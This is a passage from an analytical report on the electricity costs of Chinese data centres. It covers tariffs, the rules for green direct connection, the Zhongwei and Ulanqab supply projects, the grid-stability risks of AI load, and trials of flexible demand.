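Connecting at a higher voltage also lowers a data centre's electricity bill, though the savings vary widely by region. With a 100-megawatt peak and a load factor of 80 percent, moving from 110 to 220 kilovolts would have saved about 19 million yuan a year in Guizhou and 5.5 million in Ningxia. The customer would have to weigh these savings against the cost of a larger substation.

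In Gansu, a data centre's official category affected its tariff more than its voltage did. The two-part tariff in the table applied only to customers classed as large industry. Other businesses paid a one-part tariff of 0.2565 yuan per kilowatt-hour at 35 kilovolts, roughly twice what a large industrial customer with an 80 percent load factor paid in total at 110 kilovolts.

### Why final prices differ

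The electricity price most often quoted for western computing is about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, in Hohhot, next to the Horinger cluster. A site in Shanghai reportedly pays about 0.75 yuan. Zhongwei's figure is also 0.36 yuan, but this is a forecast for when its renewable project is complete. Shaoguan's price reportedly fell by 22.1 percent, but it cannot be ranked against the others without a starting price.

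Quoted prices do not always include the same charges, and leaving out the demand charge alone can make a price look 0.05 yuan per kilowatt-hour lower. Hohhot's price could plausibly cover the full bill. Under the 2023 rates, western Inner Mongolia's grid tariff came to 0.106 yuan at 110 kilovolts and a load factor of 80 percent. If surcharges are about 0.03 yuan, as in Henan, roughly 0.22 yuan of Hohhot's price is left for the electricity, line losses and system operation.

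If both prices are full bills, the grid tariff accounts for little of the 0.39 yuan gap. On the same assumptions, Shanghai's tariff was 0.13 to 0.19 yuan, depending on the customer's category. That is 0.03 to 0.09 yuan more than in western Inner Mongolia, or at most 22 percent of the gap. Most of the rest must come from the price of electricity, the system charges and any local support.

Cheap generation probably has the most effect on what data centres pay, since the western hubs have plenty of wind, sun and coal. Selling that power to the east costs more. Guizhou's new tariff adds 0.0302 yuan to each kilowatt-hour that leaves the province, and there are further charges for the lines beyond its border and the buyer's local grid. A data centre next to the power station avoids these charges.

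The 2026 notice slightly changed the charges for regional grids, which carry power between provinces. 郭 cites an analyst's calculation that the charge fell by 0.0021 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the northwest and rose by 0.0026 yuan in north China. 郭 also reports that lower charges in the northwest may draw more energy-intensive industry there. But on 100 million kilowatt-hours, the two changes together come to less than half a million yuan, so on their own they are unlikely to affect where many data centres locate.

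How much customers save from cheap generation depends on market design. Where prices follow supply through the day, as on the western Inner Mongolia grid, users pay less when wind or sun is plentiful, but they also pay the higher prices at other times. System charges can offset part of the savings, as they did in Henan in June.

Local support is harder to see. A city can refund part of a data centre's bill, which lowers the price the operator reports without making the electricity cheaper to produce or deliver. This support lasts only as long as the city's budget and policy allow. Inner Mongolia makes its policy support conditional on building in the Horinger cluster, so a data centre elsewhere on the same grid may pay more on the same tariff.

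The claim that State Grid gives the hubs cheap power is therefore mostly wrong. State Grid does not set its own tariff, and Hohhot, where the price is low, is on another company's network. Among the six grids in the table, State Grid's three ranged from the second cheapest, Ningxia, to the most expensive, Jibei. The claim is partly true of Ningxia, where a low tariff and low line losses do help data centres. But even if the grid there had charged nothing, a customer at 220 kilovolts would have saved only about 0.10 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a quarter of the price gap between Hohhot and Shanghai.

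### Cheap power against the cost of distance

For a cluster of 10,000 AI chips that uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, a price difference of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour changes the annual electricity bill by 10 million yuan. The gap between the Hohhot and Shanghai prices would change it by 39 million yuan.

The main objection to moving west is that sending data there and back can cost as much as the cheaper electricity saves. The operator of the 10,000-chip cluster could spend up to 3.25 million yuan a month on extra network lines and other costs of distance before Shanghai became cheaper. If the price gap were 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that limit would fall to about 830,000 yuan a month.

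Whether an operator reaches the limit depends on its workload. Training an AI model can keep thousands of chips running for weeks on data that the operator sends once, so the network cost per kilowatt-hour is small. A service that constantly exchanges video or large files with users in the east needs far more network capacity for the same electricity. It may also need quick replies, which favours places near its users, such as Ulanqab for Beijing.

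Idle chips could cancel the saving even sooner. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and network equipment, costs 200,000 yuan and lasts five years. The cluster's hardware would then cost 400 million yuan a year, ten times the saving from moving to Hohhot. If the move left the chips idle for an extra tenth of the time, because there were too few customers or data arrived late, the operator would lose about as much as it had saved on electricity.

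## Direct wind and solar supply, and adjusting data centres' load

The government once asked new data centres in the hubs to "strive for" getting at least 80 percent of their electricity from green sources and now tells them to "ensure" it, according to the rating agency 大公国际 (2026).

An operator can meet the requirement without changing its supply by buying green certificates, which each record that a plant somewhere generated 1,000 kilowatt-hours of renewable electricity. It can also agree a price with a wind or solar plant in a bilateral trade, and the public grid delivers the electricity. With green direct connection, a dedicated line runs from the plant to the user, so the operator can trace the electricity physically. Tracing matters most to operators with foreign customers. In People's Daily's *中卫绿电直供数据中心，发出电几乎全部变成算力* (2026), a manager at the data centre company Zhonglian Data (中联数据)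 said that computing companies serving export markets have to document their carbon footprint.

On 8 May 2026, four central agencies issued an action plan on AI and energy. Zhao and colleagues report that it aims for a secure, green and economical energy supply for AI by 2027, and for AI and the energy sector to strengthen each other significantly by 2030. On 20 May, the planning commission and the National Energy Administration opened direct connection to groups of users.

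### Who may connect directly

The same two agencies had set the basic rules a year earlier in notice 650, *关于有序推动绿电直连发展有关事项的通知* (2025). The notice allowed a wind, solar or biomass plant to supply a single user over a dedicated line. New users could build plants alongside their own sites. Existing users qualified only if they had their own coal or gas plant whose output they could reduce, or if they exported goods and needed to cut emissions.

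A project that stays connected to the public grid must use at least 60 percent of the electricity its plant could generate. That electricity must also cover at least 30 percent of the user's consumption, rising to 35 percent by 2030. Exports should generally stay below 20 percent of possible generation, and are banned in provinces without a continuously running spot market.

Any company except a grid company may invest in a direct-supply project. The grid company must connect eligible projects and supply them up to the capacity they declare. Each project must keep the power it exchanges with the grid within that limit and is responsible for outages it causes.

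The single-user rule suited data centre parks poorly, because many companies share one site. Notice 688 of May 2026 (in English in GMT8 Press' *Two departments*) lets one project supply several companies and keeps the same minimum shares. It also lets existing users who want green power take part. Inner Mongolia's rules for multi-user projects, from September 2026, give priority to computing facilities. Shanghai's *上海市绿电直连有序发展工作方案* (2026) allows a project to divide its green electricity among users hour by hour, in proportion to what each consumes.

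These minimums are far below what a hub data centre needs. If its own plant covers only 30 percent of its consumption, it has to get another 50 percent through trade or certificates.

### What a project pays for backup

A directly connected project still pays for the public grid, which has to be ready whenever the wind or sun fails. Notice 1192, *关于完善价格机制促进新能源发电就近消纳的通知* (2025), bases most of that payment on capacity. Since 1 October 2025, the monthly grid charge has been:

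*ordinary capacity or demand charge + (charge per kilowatt-hour × average load factor × 730 hours × capacity connected to the public grid)*

The load factor is the provincial average for businesses on the two-part tariff at 110 kilovolts and above, and 730 is the number of hours in an average month. A project therefore pays as if it used its connection as much as an average large customer does, however little power it draws. Projects with no link to the public grid pay nothing.

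The effect on a data centre depends on whether it keeps spare transformers running. At Henan's August 2026 rates, a site with a peak load of 100 megawatts and a load factor of 80 percent would pay 5.72 million yuan a month in per-kilowatt-hour charges as an ordinary customer, on top of its demand charge. The formula would cut the per-kilowatt-hour charges to 3.29 million yuan with one 100-megavolt-ampere transformer in service, but raise them to 6.58 million with two, because it counts every transformer that runs at the same time.

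Projects that need backup capacity for reliability can stay on the ordinary two-part tariff instead. They then pay the charge per kilowatt-hour on all the electricity they use, including what arrives over their own line. The example site would again pay 5.72 million yuan in grid tariff, but it would still avoid system operation charges and line losses on its direct supply. If that supply met 30 percent of its needs, the site would save about 1 million yuan a month.

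The commission wants the formula to encourage smaller grid connections, with batteries or flexible demand covering the difference. But a data centre that has to run through windless nights cannot shrink its connection much.

### How Zhongwei's supply works

The best-known direct supply project is Datang's in Zhongwei. The company planned to spend 8.7 billion yuan on its 500-megawatt solar farm and a 1.5-gigawatt wind farm. The solar farm supplies the data centres over four 110-kilovolt lines, while the wind farm sells them electricity through the public grid. According to 谷, Datang's plan treats existing and new load differently.

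| Load | Peak | Yearly use | Supply in solar hours | Supply at other times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 105 MW | 0.74 TWh | Wind power through the public grid | Wind power through the public grid |
| New | 192 MW | 1.55 TWh | Solar power over the dedicated lines | Wind power through the public grid |

Datang chose trade for the existing load because rewiring finished data centres for a direct supply would cost too much.

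The four lines are separate from the public grid, but the solar farm also connects to two public substations, Shapotou (750 kilovolts) and Saishang (330 kilovolts). The wind farm feeds into a third, Tiandushan, and everything it sells to the data centres travels over State Grid's network. Some reports give the impression that the scheme bypasses the public grid. The Next Web's *China wants its green power wired straight into the data centre* (2026) states that the four lines do not pass through it, and a television report carried by 环球网 in May 2026 stated that the solar farm's output does not go onto the grid.

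The solar farm should generate about 0.97 terawatt-hours a year, or 42 percent of the 2.29 terawatt-hours in Datang's plan. Both reports give the share as half, which is slightly too high.

The dedicated lines can deliver an even smaller share directly. The new load averages 177 megawatts, and the sun is up for about half the hours in a year. Without storage, the lines could deliver at most about 780 gigawatt-hours, or 34 percent of the total, and weak sun in the mornings and evenings must reduce that further. At midday, the farm can produce more than twice what the new load needs, and Datang has to store the surplus, send it to the public grid or waste it.

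Direct supply cuts losses. Jin Liang, deputy general manager of Datang's Zhongwei company, told People's Daily that they fall from about 5 percent to less than 3, which would save roughly 20 gigawatt-hours a year. The lower losses should not change the data centres' PUE, which counts only the electricity used inside the data centre, although Jin said they help control it.

### A yearly surplus and a windless night

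Once the wind farm is complete, the two plants should generate 4.3 terawatt-hours a year, nearly twice the planned demand. Jin expects them to provide green power around the clock.

The wind and solar farms can meet the data centres' demand over a year as a whole, but not in every hour. The existing and new loads together peak at 297 megawatts, so after dark the wind farm has to run at about a fifth of its capacity to cover them. When its output falls below that, batteries or other power stations on State Grid's network have to supply the rest. The grid company therefore needs enough lines and transformers for the full load, even if it delivers less electricity over the year.

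In late September 2026, a 330-kilovolt substation was being built near the cloud base to serve new computing load, as 新华网's *宁夏中卫：算电协同 绿色发展* (2026) shows.

The wind farm is behind schedule. In March, Datang planned to have all of it connected in June, and by July the date had slipped to September. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) described it as still under construction on 18 August. *算电协同的宁夏解法* (赵, 2026), published on 10 October, uses the present tense to describe it as supplying the computing companies, but doesn't give an opening date or say how many turbines were running. Part of the wind farm is probably in service, but its completion is unconfirmed.

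Demand may also outgrow the plan. 赵 reports that Ningxia's data centres used 1.64 terawatt-hours by the end of August, more than double the figure a year earlier. At that pace they would use about 2.5 terawatt-hours in 2026. This estimate covers the whole region, but it is already higher than the 2.29 terawatt-hours Datang planned for.

The Zhongwei park got more than 65 percent of its electricity from green sources in 2025, according to Zhao and colleagues. The direct supply began in February 2026, and a China Mobile facility that takes solar power directly has since passed the required 80 percent.

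### Centrin's project in Ulanqab

Centrin Data's computing base in Ulanqab, on Inner Mongolia Power's grid, started using direct supply earlier, on 15 July 2025, according to SMM's *The first direct connection project of green electricity for data centers nationwide* (2025). The project has 300 megawatts of generating capacity, which GMT8 Press reports as 200 megawatts of wind and 100 of solar. A dedicated 16-kilometre line carries the electricity to the base, and a 45-megawatt battery system stores some of it.

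Two-thirds of Centrin's generating capacity is wind, so its own line can carry power at night, whereas Zhongwei's dedicated lines carry only solar power. Centrin's base is expected to use 848 gigawatt-hours of its own green electricity a year, according to Xinhua's *Red eléctrica integral sustenta Mongolia Interior como nuevo centro mundial de potencia* (2026). That is an average of 97 megawatts, and almost as much as Zhongwei's entire solar farm is expected to generate, although Centrin has only 60 percent of the solar farm's capacity.

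Centrin relies on the public grid too. The base uses its own wind and solar power first, stores any surplus in a battery, and draws on that and then the grid when generation falls short. Its operations manager told Xinhua that the base also runs more computing work when wind and sun are plentiful.

Direct supply is spreading on the same grid. In Horinger, the power producer Huadian built 360 megawatts of wind and solar that supply 43 percent of a data centre project's electricity, as 杨 and 张 (2026) report in *算电协同（上）*. Huadian planned to raise that share to more than 86 percent by finishing two more phases in 2026. Ulanqab has approved more than a gigawatt of additional wind and solar for direct connection. The city's computing industry used 4.3 terawatt-hours in 2025 and could use 9 in 2026, so Centrin's supply is still a small part of the total.

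### Obstacles at Qingyang

Distance is the most obvious problem in Qingyang. Tian and Jiang report that wind and solar farms there are often more than 100 kilometres from the data centres. By comparison, Centrin's line is 16 kilometres long, and Zhongwei's solar farm is about 5 kilometres from the computing park. A developer has to pay for the whole dedicated line, and a longer route requires more land and crosses more roads and other lines.

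Some projects in Qingyang also cannot sell their surplus power. This weakens the business case most in the early years, when a plant may be finished before the servers it is meant to supply have arrived. A slow start could also leave a project unable to meet the requirement that it use at least 60 percent of the power it generates.

Tian and Jiang name slow approvals, expensive storage and the difficulty of agreeing long contracts as wider problems for direct supply. Long contracts are hard to agree because a wind farm earns back its cost over decades, while a data centre operator may not know how much computing its customers will want in three years.

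### Why AI load is hard on a grid rich in renewables

A data centre's demand looks steady from hour to hour, but its chips can change their power draw within half a millisecond to a millisecond, far too fast for a dispatcher to respond. According to Zhao and colleagues, the load of a gigawatt-scale computing centre could swing by 10 megawatts, or 1 percent, that quickly.

Coal and hydropower stations automatically soften sudden changes in demand. When demand jumps, their heavy spinning turbines slow slightly, and some of the energy of their motion becomes electricity. Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics, which normally follow the grid's voltage and frequency instead of holding them steady.

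The problem is sharpest in northern Hebei. 潘 (2026) reports in *冀北亿千瓦级新能源场景服务京津冀产业协同发展* that wind and solar made up 73.64 percent of generating capacity there at the end of October 2026, and 55 percent of the electricity generated. In October, State Grid Jibei tested wind turbines in Zhangjiakou with modified controls that help keep voltage and frequency steady. The company also monitors the electricity use of 117 computing centres, which gives its planners some idea of how busy each one is.

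Data centres can cause a larger shock if many disconnect at once. When voltage dips, their protective equipment switches them to batteries and generators. In northern Virginia in July 2024, a storm caused a small voltage disturbance, and about 60 data centres disconnected from the grid within seconds. Demand fell by 1,500 megawatts, so power stations were producing too much and the grid's frequency rose.

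Zhangjiakou could face an event of similar size. Its data industry used 9.54 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Beijing Daily's *官厅湖畔崛起算力“超级大脑”* (2026). That is an average of about 1,090 megawatts. One way to reduce the risk is to set data centres' protection so that they stay connected through brief dips.

### Tests of adjustable load

Grid companies also want data centres to use less electricity at peak times and more when wind and sun are plentiful. An operator can postpone non-urgent work, send it to another city, or switch to its own batteries or generators. A virtual power plant, a platform that controls many users' loads together, can coordinate these changes. The table lists the main trials.

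| Trial | Who took part | Load reduced | Timing | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, December 2025 | 104 AI processors | 50 kW | Within 3 minutes | Not reported |
| Guangdong, May 2026 | 3 telecom data centres | Not reported | Follows market prices | Savings on electricity |
| Shanghai, July 2026 | 16 operators | 97.8 MW | Within a two-hour window | Not reported |
| State Grid Jibei, summer 2026 | 11 data centres | 100.64 MW | Within 10 minutes, duration not reported | Not reported |
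| Fujian to Ningxia, September 2026 | Trial racks in Fuzhou and Xiamen | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

In the December test, State Grid's Shanghai company and China Telecom simulated a local peak in electricity demand and moved language and video recognition tasks to Fujian without interrupting them. This reduced demand on Shanghai's grid but saved little or no electricity overall, because the processors in Fujian needed power to do the same work.

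The July test was almost 2,000 times as large, but much of the difference may come from the methods used. Li (2026), in *Shanghai’s computing-grid coordination marks a national first*, reports that operators adjusted their power use, moved tasks to other regions and switched to diesel generators when necessary, but does not give the share of each. A data centre that switches to diesel reduces demand on the grid during a peak, but it keeps computing and burns fuel in the city, so the 97.8 megawatts is not a measure of how much computing can be moved to other regions.

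The evidence for the Jibei test is weaker. Its figures come from Daily News' *China's Computing Power Electricity Consumption Surges, Driving Computing-Grid Coordination*, an automated news summary. 潘 does not mention the test in a December 2026 account of State Grid Jibei's work with computing centres. If the figures are right, each data centre cut its load by about 9 megawatts on average. The total cut would equal about 9 percent of the average load of Zhangjiakou's data industry in 2025.

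Guangdong's trial, on Southern Grid's network, is closer to everyday operation because spot prices give data centre operators a reason to take part. Three large telecom data centres do more non-urgent work when prices fall and less when they rise. Ningxia is trying something similar with hourly trading of green power, which encourages operators to move flexible work to midday.

A planned test shows that the controls work and that willing operators can respond on a chosen day, but not whether they would respond on the fifth evening of a heatwave, when their customers are busy and the backup generators have already run for days. A response that takes three or ten minutes is also too slow to counter swings that happen within a millisecond.

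Cost is likely to limit how often operators adjust their load. A 10,000-chip cluster with assumed hardware costs of 400 million yuan a year spends about 4 yuan on hardware for every kilowatt-hour it uses, more than three times Henan's highest electricity price in August 2026. An operator with busy chips would therefore lose more by pausing them than it saved on power, unless someone paid it to stop. A half-empty data centre can shift its work much more cheaply because it can catch up later on its spare chips.

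The government plans for much more flexibility of this kind. Its power system plan for 2026 to 2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, sets a target of more than 50 gigawatts of adjustable capacity in virtual power plants by 2030, up from 16.85 gigawatts in 2025. The July test in Shanghai and the Jibei test together come to about 0.2 gigawatts.
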